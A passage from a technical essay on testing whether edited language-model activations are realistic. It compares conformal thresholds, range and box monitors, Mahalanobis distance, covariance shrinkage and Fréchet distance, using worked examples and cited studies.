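Probe readings are easier to interpret, and they are few enough that a modest sample can show which combinations occur. But they omit most of the activation. With 100 linear probes and 4,096 coordinates, an activation can change in at least 3,996 independent directions without affecting any reading. A concept edit also sets some of the readings directly, so their individual values are weak evidence of whether the edit is realistic. I would check the combination of readings and the whole activation separately.

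Some differences between natural and artificial activations appear only when later layers process them. Finlayson and colleagues generated artificial activations from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as natural ones, so any comparison of means and covariances would accept them. They ran both kinds through later layers and measured how much each vector's length changed. Natural activations grew moderately, while the artificial ones shrank at many layers. At the best layer of each of three models, this measure separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997. AUROC is the chance that a measure ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

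### Setting the threshold

A raw score is hard to interpret without knowing the typical scores of natural activations. Typical Mahalanobis distances, for instance, rise with the number of dimensions. The usual solution is to set some natural activations aside, fit the score on the rest, and then score the ones set aside. The two sets have to be separate because activations used to fit a score often get results that are too favourable. For example, the distance to the nearest reference activation is zero for every member of the reference set.

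Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, turn the held-out scores into a p-value. If higher scores mean less natural, the formula is

p = (1 + number of held-out activations that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of held-out activations. A new natural activation from the same distribution has at most a 1% chance of getting a p-value of 0.01 or less, averaged over possible held-out samples. This is true for any score, however poor.

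Suppose we have 2,000 held-out activations and accept a false-alarm rate of 1%. The p-value is at most 0.01 when no more than 19 held-out activations score at least as high as the edited one, so the threshold is the 20th-highest held-out score, and we flag any edit above it. If that score is 71.3, an edit that scores 74 with 11 held-out activations at or above it has p = 12/2,001 = 0.006, so we flag it. An edit that scores 68 with 34 at or above it has p = 35/2,001 = 0.017, so we don't.

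The 1% rate is an average over possible held-out samples, so the actual rate for any one sample can be higher or lower. Bates and colleagues give the distribution of the actual rate for continuous scores. In this example it is Beta(20, 1981), which puts the rate between about 0.6% and 1.5% in 95% of cases. With fewer than 99 held-out activations, the smallest possible p-value is above 0.01, so a 1% threshold can't flag anything. This limits how narrowly we can define the target class.

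The held-out activations should have the target concept values and come from the same site as the edit. If the target values are rare, even natural activations that have them may score high against a pooled reference set, and a pooled threshold would then flag good edits too often. Stray activations cause the opposite problem. If 20 of the 2,000 held-out activations come from first tokens and have enormous scores, they fill the top 1%, and the threshold becomes far too high for everything else. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) describes how outliers in the calibration data usually make the test too lenient, so it misses real outliers.

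When testing 500 edits that are all perfectly natural, a 1% threshold would still flag about five. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged edits. It sorts the p-values of m edits, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most k/m times the chosen rate, and flags the edits with the k smallest p-values. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that these p-values depend on each other because they all use the same held-out sample. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still works on average. But it can need a large held-out sample. With 500 edits, a 10% rate and 2,000 held-out activations, it can never flag one or two extreme edits among otherwise ordinary ones, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/2,001.

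Fisher's method, which combines many p-values into one test of a whole batch, gives too many false alarms when the p-values are dependent in this way. Bates and colleagues calculate that with three times as many test cases as held-out ones, its false-alarm rate is about 20% when it should be 5%.

Scores that compare whole batches also need a natural baseline, because two samples from the same distribution can be far apart when there are many dimensions. For example, if we draw two samples of 1,000 points from a Gaussian with 4,096 independent coordinates of variance 1, the earth mover's distance between them is nearly 90, because almost any two points are about that far apart.

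Grant and colleagues pair each edited activation with a natural one that the edit should reproduce. For mean-difference patching, this is the activation that naturally occurs with the swapped values. For a sparse autoencoder, it is the original activation, and for DAS, it is a natural activation with the target values. They measure the distance from a sample of natural activations to the edited activations, and from the same sample to the edited activations' natural counterparts. The second distance is what the first would be if every edit had reproduced its counterpart exactly.

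## Scores that check one quantity at a time

Researchers often argue that an edited activation is realistic by reporting a few simple numbers, such as the share of coordinates in range, the length of the vector or its similarity to the original. The table applies four such checks to the two points from the narrow cloud example, where (2, 2) resembles the data and (2, −2) doesn't. A z-score is the number of standard deviations between a value and the mean.

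| Check | (2, 2) | (2, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest z-score, ignoring sign | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of the coordinates' log densities | −5.84 | −5.84 |
| Length of the vector | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Position along the first principal component | 2.83 | 0 |

The first three checks can't tell the points apart. The fourth makes the unnatural point look more average than the natural one.

### Why separate checks miss combinations

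Suppose we write the reference set as a table with one row per natural activation and one column per coordinate, and shuffle each column independently. Every column still contains the same numbers, so each coordinate keeps its range, mean, standard deviation and histogram. But each row now combines values from randomly chosen activations, so the coordinates no longer depend on each other.

A score that uses only the separate columns is the same whether we fit it on the original table or the shuffled one. It gives an edited activation the same result whether the natural coordinates rise together, move in opposite directions or are unrelated. These cases differ only in the dependence term, so the score can't measure that term. The largest z-score, the number of out-of-range values and the sum of the columns' log densities all have this limitation.

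Calibrating the threshold on natural activations doesn't help and can make things worse. Suppose an activation has 4,096 Gaussian coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, and the score is the sum of their squares, which is 4,096 on average. If natural activations vary equally in just 100 directions, many coordinates are large at the same time, so the scores vary widely and the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is about 36% above the average. Shuffling the columns makes the coordinates independent, so large and small squares balance out and nearly all scores fall within 7% of the average. The check would almost never flag the shuffled activations, even though they combine coordinate values in unnatural ways.

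### Ranges and z-scores

The simplest range check stores the minimum and maximum of each coordinate in the reference set. With n reference activations, a new natural value has a 2/(n + 1) chance of falling outside that range, if the values are continuous. That chance is only 0.1% for 2,000 activations, but a new natural activation with 4,096 coordinates will have about four of them out of range on average. If the coordinates were independent, rejecting every activation with any coordinate out of range would reject 98% of natural activations. A better check counts the coordinates out of range and compares that count with the counts for held-out natural activations.

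The same problem affects z-scores. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes a rule that accepts values within three standard deviations of the mean, which covers about 99.7% of a Gaussian. A natural activation with 4,096 Gaussian coordinates would still have 11 values outside these limits on average. The paper also illustrates a point, much like (2, −2), that the rule accepts because both neuron values are within the limits, even though the point lies outside the ellipse of natural activations.

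A range check on probe readings is most informative for the concepts the user didn't set, because the edit could have pushed those readings out of range.

### Histograms

Ranges and z-scores also miss gaps. If a neuron's natural values cluster around −1 and 1, a value of 0 is in range and at the mean, but it may never occur. A histogram would show the gap. Histogram scores typically estimate each coordinate's density and add the logarithms. This gives the marginal part of the log density and leaves out the dependence term, as if the coordinates were independent.

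The score in *COPOD* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) ignores dependence between variables, although the paper calls its outlier detector "copula-based" and begins with Sklar's theorem. The method replaces the joint tail probability with a product of separate ones. For each variable, it finds the share of the data at or below the point's value and the share at or above it. It then sums the negative logarithms of the lower shares, of the upper shares, and of whichever share lies on the side of each variable's longer tail. The score is the largest of the three sums.

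In the narrow cloud, which has no skew, this gives 7.57 for both (2, 2) and (−2, −2), but only 3.81 for (2, −2). A higher score means a more unusual point, so the method ranks the unnatural point as the most ordinary of the three. It would give the same scores if the correlation were −0.95 and (2, −2) were the natural point. When testing a score on these points, we therefore need to check that it rates (2, −2) as less natural than the other two, not just that its values differ.

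COPOD still does well on ordinary outliers. In tests on 30 public datasets, it had the best average results of ten detectors, with an AUROC of 0.82. Presumably many of the outliers in those datasets have an extreme value in at least one variable. COPOD's separate terms also show which variables make a point an outlier.

In *Neuron Activation Coverage*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) use histograms to recognise images unlike a network's training data. They give each neuron a coverage score of 1 if its current state was common during training and a lower score if it was rare, then average the scores over the neurons. This method beat 21 earlier ones on three benchmarks. A neuron's state here is its output multiplied by a gradient that reflects the neuron's influence on the prediction. The gradient also depends on other neurons, so the scores include some information about combinations of neurons'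 states.

Averaging can hide even marginal problems. In a layer with 512 neurons, one neuron in a state that never occurred in training lowers the average by at most 0.2%, so it helps to check the worst-scoring neurons as well as the average.

### Length and cosine similarity

An activation's norm (its length) and its cosine similarity to the original activation each reduce the vector to one number. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

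In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) use both measures to argue that their edits are natural. They study how language models, mainly Gemma 3 27B, produce the confidence they state in their answers. One edit adds a vector at the newline after the answer. The vector is the difference between the mean activations of 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence trials, scaled to 3% of the activation's length and multiplied by a strength of 2 or 5. Another edit replaces the activation with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials.

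The table shows their results at layer 25. For comparison, the last row gives the 5th to 95th percentile for pairs of natural activations from 3,000 trials.

| Comparison at the newline | Cosine similarity | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Original and steered, strength 2 | 0.999 | 0.96 to 1.04 |
| Original and steered, strength 5 | 0.992 to 0.994 | 0.91 to 1.10 |
| Original and average | 0.999 | 0.995 |
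| Two natural activations | 0.998 to 1.000 | 0.90 to 1.10 |

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that all these edits are well within the natural distribution, but at strength 5 the cosine similarities are below the natural 5th percentile. The most extreme edit turns the activation by about 7.3 degrees, twice the 3.6 degrees that correspond to that percentile.

Two activations with a cosine similarity of 0.99 can still differ substantially. If two vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of s, the distance between them is √(2 − 2s) times that length. For s = 0.99, the distance is 14% of the length, or 9 units for activations of length 64. A move of 9 units is three standard deviations in a direction where natural activations have a standard deviation of 3, but 90 in a direction where the standard deviation is 0.1.

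Cosine similarity is especially insensitive when all natural activations share a large component, as the values above 0.99 between different trials suggest. Suppose every activation consists of a shared part of length 100 and an individual part of length 5 at right angles to it. Reversing the individual part leaves the length unchanged and gives a cosine similarity of 0.995. If we subtract the shared part first, the similarity is −1. Subtracting the reference mean before computing cosines therefore improves the score with little extra computation, but the result is still a single number.

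Another limitation is that the average activation easily passes both checks, even though Kumaran and colleagues describe it as an uninformative average that doesn't represent medium confidence. An average can be close to many natural activations in angle and length without being a natural activation itself, as with the centre of the loop of weekdays.

Their control experiment is more convincing. They made similarly large changes at the next token and found no effect on the stated confidence, so the effect at the newline is unlikely to be a generic result of disturbing the network. But this doesn't show that the edited activations are natural, since a hidden pathway could depend on the newline position alone.

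### Plots of two principal components

A plot of the first two principal components shows more than a single number, and it can reveal curves and gaps.

The plots by Laguna and colleagues are stronger evidence at λ = 0.4, where many edited activations left the cloud of originals, than at λ = 0.2, where most stayed inside. A point outside the cloud in two dimensions must also be outside it in the full space. But the layer has 256 units, so a point inside could still be far from the data in the 254 directions the plot leaves out.

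The plot also depends on which activations we use to compute the components. If we use only natural activations, it shows the directions in which they vary most, whatever the edit did. Grant and colleagues use natural and edited activations together, so a large enough shift caused by the edit can become one of the plotted directions.

The shift may have to be very large to appear in the plot. Suppose there are equally many natural and edited activations, and the edit moves each edited activation by δ in a direction where the natural standard deviation is 0.1. The combined variance in that direction is 0.1² + δ²/4. If the second natural component has a standard deviation of 5, the shift direction replaces that component in the plot only when δ exceeds about 10, or 100 natural standard deviations.

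For their mean-difference edits, Grant and colleagues plotted the layer with the smallest earth mover's distance in the full space. They also note that this distance didn't necessarily match how far apart the activations looked in the plots.

### Box monitors

In the first section, a box was the set of all combinations of values that are individually in range. Researchers in neural-network verification use such boxes to detect unfamiliar inputs while a network is running. The monitor that Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, propose works as follows:

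1. Run the network on its training data and collect the activations of correctly classified inputs.
2. Divide the activations of each class into clusters of nearby points.
3. For each cluster, store the minimum and maximum of every neuron. These ranges define a box.
4. For a new input, find the boxes of the class the network predicts, and give a warning if the activation isn't in any of them.

For a concept edit, the corresponding boxes would come from natural activations with the target concept values.

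Each box ignores combinations, and by the patch-closure theorem, copying coordinates between two points in a box never leaves it. Using several boxes recovers some joint information because an activation has to fit all the ranges of the same box. An example in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) has two neurons and four activations in two clusters:

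| Box | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 0.078 to 0.222 | 0.062 to 0.162 |
| Cluster 2 | 0.69 to 0.79 | 0.61 to 0.71 |
| One box for both | 0.078 to 0.79 | 0.062 to 0.71 |

The point (0.75, 0.1) takes its first value from cluster 2 and its second from cluster 1. It lies inside the single box but outside both cluster boxes, which together cover about 5% of the single box's area.

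In the narrow cloud, splitting the activations into a lower-left and an upper-right half is enough to exclude (2, −2). The upper-right box includes z₁ = 2, but its z₂ values hardly go below −0.5. The same two boxes would still contain (1, 0), although its coordinates differ by 1, which is more than three standard deviations. Excluding that point requires smaller boxes.

Smaller boxes contain fewer activations, which makes their limits less reliable. If we divide 2,000 natural activations into 40 clusters of 50, a new member of a cluster will be outside its box in roughly 160 of 4,096 coordinates on average. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) replaces a strict yes-or-no rule with a count of the values outside each box, and takes the smallest count. It also tests a score that adds up how far outside the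 values are.

Yahiaoui and colleagues varied the number of clusters, using a clustering method that favours compact groups. More clusters improved detection on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. On CIFAR-100, which has fewer images per class, more clusters made it slightly harder to detect unfamiliar images that resembled the training data. For these images, the basic counting score had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.80 for a nearest-neighbour score. For images that were more clearly different, the box score had the higher AUROC, at 0.88 against 0.82. An extended version that averages over the classes to which the network assigns high probability roughly closed the gap for images that resembled the training data.

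Cheng and colleagues describe a monitor that checks combinations of neurons, but only by whether each neuron is on or off. It stores every on-off pattern found in the training data and warns when a new pattern appears. It can also be set to warn only when a pattern differs from every stored one in more than a chosen number of neurons. If "on" means above 0, this monitor would accept (2, −2), because about 10% of activations in the narrow cloud have coordinates with opposite signs. Almost all of these are near the centre, but the on-off pattern doesn't record distance from the centre. Splitting each coordinate's range at −1, 0 and 1 would make (2, −2) a new pattern.

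Henzinger and colleagues also tried adding limits for every pair of neurons, which turns the boxes into shapes called octagons. A limit on z₁ − z₂ catches (2, −2). But a layer with 4,096 neurons has about 8.4 million pairs, and limits on pairs can still miss combinations of three or more values. In a test with handwritten digits, plain boxes on four layers detected more unfamiliar digits than octagons on one layer, gave fewer false warnings, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. This doesn't mean boxes are better for concept edits, because an unfamiliar digit can change many neurons in several layers, while an edit may leave every neuron in range and change only the combination of values.

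### What a failure and a pass are worth

If an edit fails a calibrated range check, that is a good reason to doubt it, and the check shows which coordinates or readings are responsible. The check also takes little enough compute to run on every edit. Passing it is weaker evidence, because a point can be inside every range and still be unrealistic. Henzinger and colleagues describe this limit for their monitor, where a point inside the boxes may still be unlike the activations used to build them, even though any point outside is definitely outside the region the boxes describe.

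Passing a check is informative only if the edit could have failed it. If a large mean-difference shift passes, we at least know that it didn't push many coordinates beyond their usual values. But an edit that copies coordinates from one reference activation into another will always pass a range check on each coordinate, so passing is no evidence that the edited activation is realistic.

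## Scores built on means and covariances

A score must use information about how coordinates vary together to detect an unusual combination. The simplest source is the covariance matrix, which has one number for each pair of coordinates. Scores built on it easily separate (2, 2) from (2, −2). They can still fail when the activation has thousands of coordinates, when a rule involves three quantities at once, or when the natural region has a hole.

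### Mahalanobis distance

Let μ be the mean of the reference set and Σ its covariance matrix. The squared Mahalanobis distance of an activation z is

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

With a single coordinate, D is the ordinary z-score without its sign. With two coordinates that have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the formula becomes

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

In the narrow cloud, ρ is 0.95 and the denominator is 0.0975. For (2, 2), the numerator is 4 − 7.6 + 4 = 0.4, so D² = 4.1. For (2, −2), the middle term changes sign, so the numerator is 15.6 and D² = 160. About 13% of natural activations have a D² of at least 4.1, but fewer than one in 10³⁴ reach 160.

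Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, use an equivalent formula that makes the reason clearer:

D² = Σ yᵢ² / λᵢ

Here yᵢ is the activation's position along principal component i, measured from the mean, and λᵢ is the natural variance along that component. So D² is the sum of the activation's squared z-scores along the principal components. Both points are 2.83 from the mean, but (2, 2) lies along the component with variance 1.95 and (2, −2) along the one with variance 0.05. Dividing the squared distance, 8, by these variances gives D² values of 4.1 and 160.

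A high D² doesn't always mean that the combination is wrong. The point (5, 5) fits the correlation perfectly well, but its D² is 25.6 because both values are extreme. If the activations are Gaussian, we can isolate the dependence term by subtracting the squared z-scores of the separate coordinates:

log c = −½ log det R − ½ (D² − Σ zᵢ²)

In this formula, zᵢ is the z-score of coordinate i and R is the correlation matrix, so the first part is the same for every activation. The difference in brackets averages 0 over natural activations. It is −24.4 for (5, 5), −3.9 for (2, 2) and 152 for (2, −2), so only the last point has an unusual combination. This takes almost no extra computation and is worth reporting next to D².

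### PCA residuals and Gram matrices

Principal component analysis (PCA) also gives a simpler score. *SubspaceAD* (2026), a method for finding defects in images, keeps enough principal components to explain a chosen share of the variance and measures what they leave out. If the columns of C are the retained components, the squared residual is

‖(z − μ) − CCᵀ(z − μ)‖²

The residual gives every discarded direction the same weight, so it doesn't require a separate variance estimate for each. It also doesn't depend on where a point lies along the retained components. In the narrow cloud, for example, (10, 10) has a residual of 0 if we keep only the first component.

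Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, check pairs of values in another way. They study image classifiers, where each channel of a layer has one value per image position. The Gram matrix contains, for every pair of channels, the sum over positions of the product of their values. The method works as follows:

1. For each class, store the smallest and largest value of every Gram entry over the training images that the network assigns to that class.
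2. For a new image, compare each entry with the stored range for the predicted class. An entry inside the range adds nothing to the score. An entry outside it adds the distance to the nearest limit, divided by the size of that limit.
3. Add up the deviations in each layer, divide by the layer's average deviation on held-out images, and sum over the layers.

For an activation at a single token position, the entry for two coordinates is their product, which is 4 for (2, 2) and −4 for (2, −2). If the smallest product in the reference set is −0.2, then (2, −2) has a deviation of 3.8/0.2 = 19. The table adds the point (1, 0), which was inside one of the two boxes in the previous section although its coordinates differ by more than three natural standard deviations.

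| Score | (2, 2) | (2, −2) | (1, 0) | At least 99% of natural activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D² | 4.1 | 160 | 10.3 | 9.3 or lower |
| Squared PCA residual, first component kept | 0 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.34 or lower |
| Product of the coordinates | 4 | −4 | 0 | −0.1 or higher |

The product check accepts (1, 0) because a product of 0 is common near the centre of the cloud.

Sastry and Oore also use "higher-order" Gram matrices. They raise each value to a power p, up to 10, multiply and sum as before, and take the p-th root. This gives more weight to positions where both channels are strongly active, and it made their detector much better. But each entry still involves only two channels. With a single position there is nothing to sum, so the root undoes the power and the higher orders add no information.

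Checking every pair is slow in a large layer, so Sastry and Oore check only the sum of each row of the matrix, which changed their results by less than 0.5%. This shortcut is risky for a single activation. For (2, −2), both row sums are 4 − 4 = 0, an ordinary value, so the check no longer detects the activation.

Their detector did best in 15 of 24 comparisons across networks and image datasets and tied for best in 6. It performed poorly when the unfamiliar images were similar to the training images. That is discouraging for using it on concept edits, which usually change only part of a natural activation.

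### Dilution in high dimensions

A whole activation can have thousands of coordinates, and each adds random variation to D². If natural activations are Gaussian with d coordinates, D² has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d).

Suppose we add d − 2 independent coordinates with variance 1 to the narrow cloud, and take a point whose first two coordinates are (2, −2) and whose other coordinates have typical values. The first two coordinates contribute 160 to D², where they would normally contribute about 2. The violation therefore adds about 158 for any d, but the natural variation in D² grows with d.

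| Coordinates | Natural D² (mean ± standard deviation) | Excess of 158, in standard deviations | Chance of a flag at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 ± 2 | 79 | Nearly 100% |
| 512 | 512 ± 32 | 4.9 | More than 99% |
| 4,096 | 4,096 ± 91 | 1.75 | About 27% |

The same edit is therefore obvious in a layer with 512 coordinates and usually missed in one with 4,096, even when we know the covariance exactly. In an earlier example, a step along a probe's direction moved the reading by 16 standard deviations. That step adds about 256 to D², which is less than three standard deviations of D² when d is 4,096.

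Real activations can make this worse. If natural activations also vary by 10% in their distance from the mean, with all directions scaling together, the standard deviation of D² is about 20% of its mean, or roughly 820 when d is 4,096. An excess of 158 is then only 0.2 standard deviations.

One remedy is to look at the terms of the sum separately. With 4,096 independent Gaussian components, the largest z-score exceeds 4.7 in only 1% of natural activations. The second principal component of the narrow cloud has a z-score of 12.6 at (2, −2), so this check flags the edit. It works here because the whole violation lies along one component. A violation spread evenly over 1,000 components would add the same total to D² but change each z-score by only 0.4.

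Another option is to compare D² before and after the edit. If the edit moves (−2, −2) to (2, −2) and leaves the independent coordinates unchanged, their contributions cancel and D² rises by 156 for any d. This comparison helps locate a problem, but the rise needs its own baseline before it can be used as a test.

### Rules that involve three readings

Suppose three probes read the signs of two numbers and the sign of their product, with 1 for positive and −1 for negative. The signs of the two numbers are independent, and each is positive half the time. The third reading always equals the first times the second, so only four of the eight combinations can occur:

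| Possible | Impossible |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, −1) |
| (1, −1, −1) | (1, −1, 1) |
| (−1, 1, −1) | (−1, 1, 1) |
| (−1, −1, 1) | (−1, −1, −1) |

Each reading has mean 0 and variance 1, and every pair has zero covariance because any two of the signs are independent. The covariance matrix is therefore the identity, so D² is the sum of the three squared readings, which equals 3 for all eight combinations.

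No score in this section can detect the impossible activations. All directions have the same variance, so PCA has no low-variance direction to measure. Each pairwise product is 1 in some natural activations and −1 in others, so a Gram check accepts both values. More data wouldn't help, because these results already use the exact covariance.

The product of all three readings is always 1 for a possible combination and −1 for an impossible one, so a score that included it could tell them apart. We could add such products as extra variables, but 4,096 coordinates have about 11.4 billion triples, while 20 probe readings have only 1,140.

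### Holes in the natural region

D² measures distance from the mean, but there may be no natural activations near the mean. Suppose one coordinate has two clusters of natural values, centred at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The midpoint, 0, is six cluster standard deviations from each centre. It is also the mean, so its D² is 0, the lowest possible score, while the cluster centres score 0.97.

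A histogram of that coordinate would show the gap, but histograms of single coordinates can miss other gaps. If the natural activations form four clusters of equal size centred at (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3), each coordinate is close to 0 half the time. The point (0, 0) then passes a check on either coordinate and has a D² of 0, although no cluster is near it. *Signature Methods in Machine Learning* (2022) describes a similar case on a sphere, where a point differs from every example in the dataset but its distance to the mean looks normal. The book instead measures the distance to the nearest example, with the same adjustment for variances and covariances.

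Concept edits can easily land in a hole in the reference data. Steering an activation halfway from one group to another moves it towards the middle of the two. In one experiment, Kumaran and colleagues replaced an activation with an average. This kind of edit gives a D² of exactly 0 if the average is taken over the whole reference set.

In high dimensions, such a low score is suspicious. If natural D² is 4,096 ± 91, a value of 0 is 45 standard deviations too low. The midpoint of two random Gaussian activations has an average D² of d/2, or 2,048, which is also far below the natural range. It therefore makes sense to flag unusually low values as well as high ones, for example by using the distance of D² from its natural median as the score. This detects interpolation between whole activations, but not an edit that moves an activation into a gap along one direction and leaves the other 4,095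 unchanged, because such an edit changes D² by only about 1.

Fitting the mean and covariance to the target class alone removes the gap between classes, though a class can still have an empty region within it. A common compromise in image classification gives each class its own mean but uses one covariance for all of them, then takes the smallest D².

### Estimating the covariance

So far we have assumed that the mean and covariance are known. In practice we estimate them from n natural activations, and the estimated covariance has nonzero variance in at most n − 1 independent directions. With 2,000 activations and 4,096 coordinates, at least 2,097 independent directions have an estimated variance of zero, so the matrix has no inverse and D² is undefined. *PhyloSDF* (2026) describes the same problem in biology, where researchers with 100 skulls would have to estimate a covariance matrix for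 about 2,048 features.

Software often gets around this with a pseudo-inverse, which gives directions without variance a weight of zero. That can remove the evidence that an activation is unnatural. In the cancellation example by Grant and colleagues, the edited activation is unnatural only because its first two coordinates differ. Those coordinates are always equal in natural activations, so a pseudo-inverse gives their difference no weight.

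A good covariance estimate needs many more activations than coordinates. Suppose we fit a Gaussian with 512 coordinates to 2,000 natural activations. The activations used for the fit have an average D² of about 512, but new natural ones average about 690 because the fit underestimates the smallest variances. The theoretical 1% threshold for 512 coordinates is 589, which would flag nearly all new natural activations. A threshold set on held-out activations avoids these false alarms but doesn't make the covariance estimate more accurate. With 4,096 coordinates, we would need about 45,000 activations to keep the increase in average D² below 10%, and few people have that many from the right site with the right concept values.

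A common solution is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance Σ̂ with a multiple of the identity matrix:

Σ_α = (1 − α) Σ̂ + α v I

Here v is the average variance of the coordinates and α is between 0 and 1. Any α above 0 makes the matrix invertible. *Gaussian Image Anomaly Detection with Greedy Eigencomponent Selection* (2023) uses a regularised estimator of this general kind and sets the regularisation strength automatically from the numbers of samples and features.

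Shrinkage raises the smallest variances the most, which makes violations in those directions harder to detect. In the narrow cloud, α = 0.1 changes the two variances from 1.95 and 0.05 to 1.855 and 0.145. The D² of (2, 2) hardly changes, but that of (2, −2) falls from 160 to 55. Among 4,096 coordinates, the violation would stand out by only 0.6 standard deviations instead of 1.75.

The effect can be much larger if a few coordinates have very large variances, because these raise v. If a direction's variance is a thousandth of v, even α = 0.01 makes it about 11 times larger. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before shrinking reduces this problem.

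### Why the low-variance directions matter

People also make the covariance easier to estimate by keeping only the principal components with the most variance. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, do this to choose how strongly to steer a language model. They add a mean-difference vector to the activation and look for the largest multiple that keeps it close to natural activations with the target behaviour:

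1. Collect activations at the last token of prompts with and without the behaviour.
2. Fit PCA to both groups together and keep enough components to explain 40% of the variance.
3. In the reduced space, compute the Mahalanobis distance from the group with the behaviour and set the limit at that group's 95th percentile.
4. Choose the largest steering strength that stays within the limit. If no strength does, choose the one that brings the activation closest.

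The last step means that some steered activations are outside the limit even in the reduced space. More importantly, the check ignores any change from steering in the discarded directions, which hold 60% of the variance. In the narrow cloud, a rule that keeps 40% of the variance keeps only the first component, so the point (2, −2) has a D² of 0.

Vogels and colleagues found that steering worked best when they kept 30–42% of the variance, which they attribute to the difficulty of estimating distances in high dimensions. Their method also avoided some severe failures. On one test of refusals with Gemma-2-2B, the steered text had a perplexity (a measure of how unlikely the text is to a language model) of 7.9, compared with 18.1 for a rival method. So a limit in the high-variance directions can help control steering strength. But these results measure behaviour and fluency, and an activation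 can produce fluent text without being jointly plausible.

A direction with little variance usually reflects a relationship that holds closely across natural activations, such as z₁ ≈ z₂ in the narrow cloud. Natural activations differ from one another mostly along the high-variance directions, so those directions are less helpful for finding combinations that never occur.

Kamoi and Kobayashi tested this on an image classifier with 512 coordinates in its last hidden layer. They trained the network on CIFAR-10 and measured how well D² separated CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of house numbers. They then calculated D² with only some of the principal components.

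| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| D², all 512 components | 0.939 |
| D², components 1–9 | 0.881 |
| D², components 10–512 | 0.941 |
| Euclidean distance from the mean | 0.893 |

The first three rows use a separate mean for each class. The first nine components explained about 70% of the variance, but leaving them out didn't hurt detection. They contained nearly all the information about the image's class. A simple classifier reached 94.1% accuracy with those nine and 20.5% with the rest. Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, likewise found that components with little variance in normal images were the crucial ones for finding defects.

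Neither study tested edited activations, and an unfamiliar image may affect a network differently than a concept edit does. Even so, the two studies give a good reason to keep the low-variance directions. With too few activations to estimate each small variance, one option is to calculate D² on the leading components and a PCA residual on the rest, with a separate threshold for each set on held-out activations.

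### The default threshold in reward-lens

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for studying reward models. One of its tools patches the output of a component, such as an attention layer, and checks whether the patched activation is natural. The tool fits a Gaussian to the component's unedited activations, calculates D and flags the patch if D is above 2 "in σ units".

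A limit of 2 makes sense for one coordinate, where 4.6% of Gaussian values are at least that far from the mean. With two coordinates, 13.5% of natural activations exceed it, including (2, 2), whose D is 2.03. The two models in Nadaf's experiments have 4,096-coordinate activations. The printed formula for D doesn't divide by √d, so a natural activation would have a D of about 64, give or take 0.7. Used as printed, the default limit of 2 would flag essentially every activation, patched or not.

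Dividing by √d wouldn't fix the default limit. Natural values would then be very close to 1, and D² would have to reach 16,384 to exceed the limit. An edit along a single direction would need to move an average activation by about 111 standard deviations. The limit has to be set using held-out natural activations of the same component. Estimating the covariance matrix would also take a lot of data. Nadaf evaluates each model on about 695 pairs of answers, and even all 1,390 answers would be too few to make the matrix invertible.

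The threshold also affects the tool's later conclusions. The tool labels a flagged patch "harmless" if its effect is less than 10% of the original reward difference between the two answers, and "pernicious" otherwise. If every patch exceeds the threshold, these labels depend only on the size of the effect. A patch that identifies an important component would then be labeled "pernicious" even if the activation were natural.

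### Fréchet distance between batches

The Fréchet distance uses means and covariances to compare two batches of activations. It is best known from image generation, where researchers use it to compare generated images with real ones. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, give the formula:

FD = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r^½ Σ_g Σ_r^½)^½)

The subscripts r and g stand for the reference and generated batches, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The formula gives the smallest average squared distance that points must move to turn one Gaussian into the other. Here, the generated batch contains the edited activations.

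The Fréchet distance does respond to correlations, but, as with the earth mover's distance earlier, sliding the whole cloud can produce the same score. In the narrow cloud, making the coordinates independent gives a distance of 0.76, and so does sliding the cloud 0.87 to the right. Lee and Kim show how to tell such cases apart by splitting the distance into the average squared movement along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Removing the correlation contributes 0.16 along the cloud's long axis and 0.60 across it, while sliding the cloud contributes 0.38 in each direction.

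They also applied this to images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with photographs from the COCO dataset. A single direction out of 2,048 accounted for 24% of the distance, mainly because the generated images had simpler compositions. In a batch of concept edits, the intended change could dominate the distance in the same way. If we steer every activation towards "fierce" and compare the batch with all natural activations, the distance includes the intended increase in fierceness. Comparing the batch with natural activations that have the target value avoids this.

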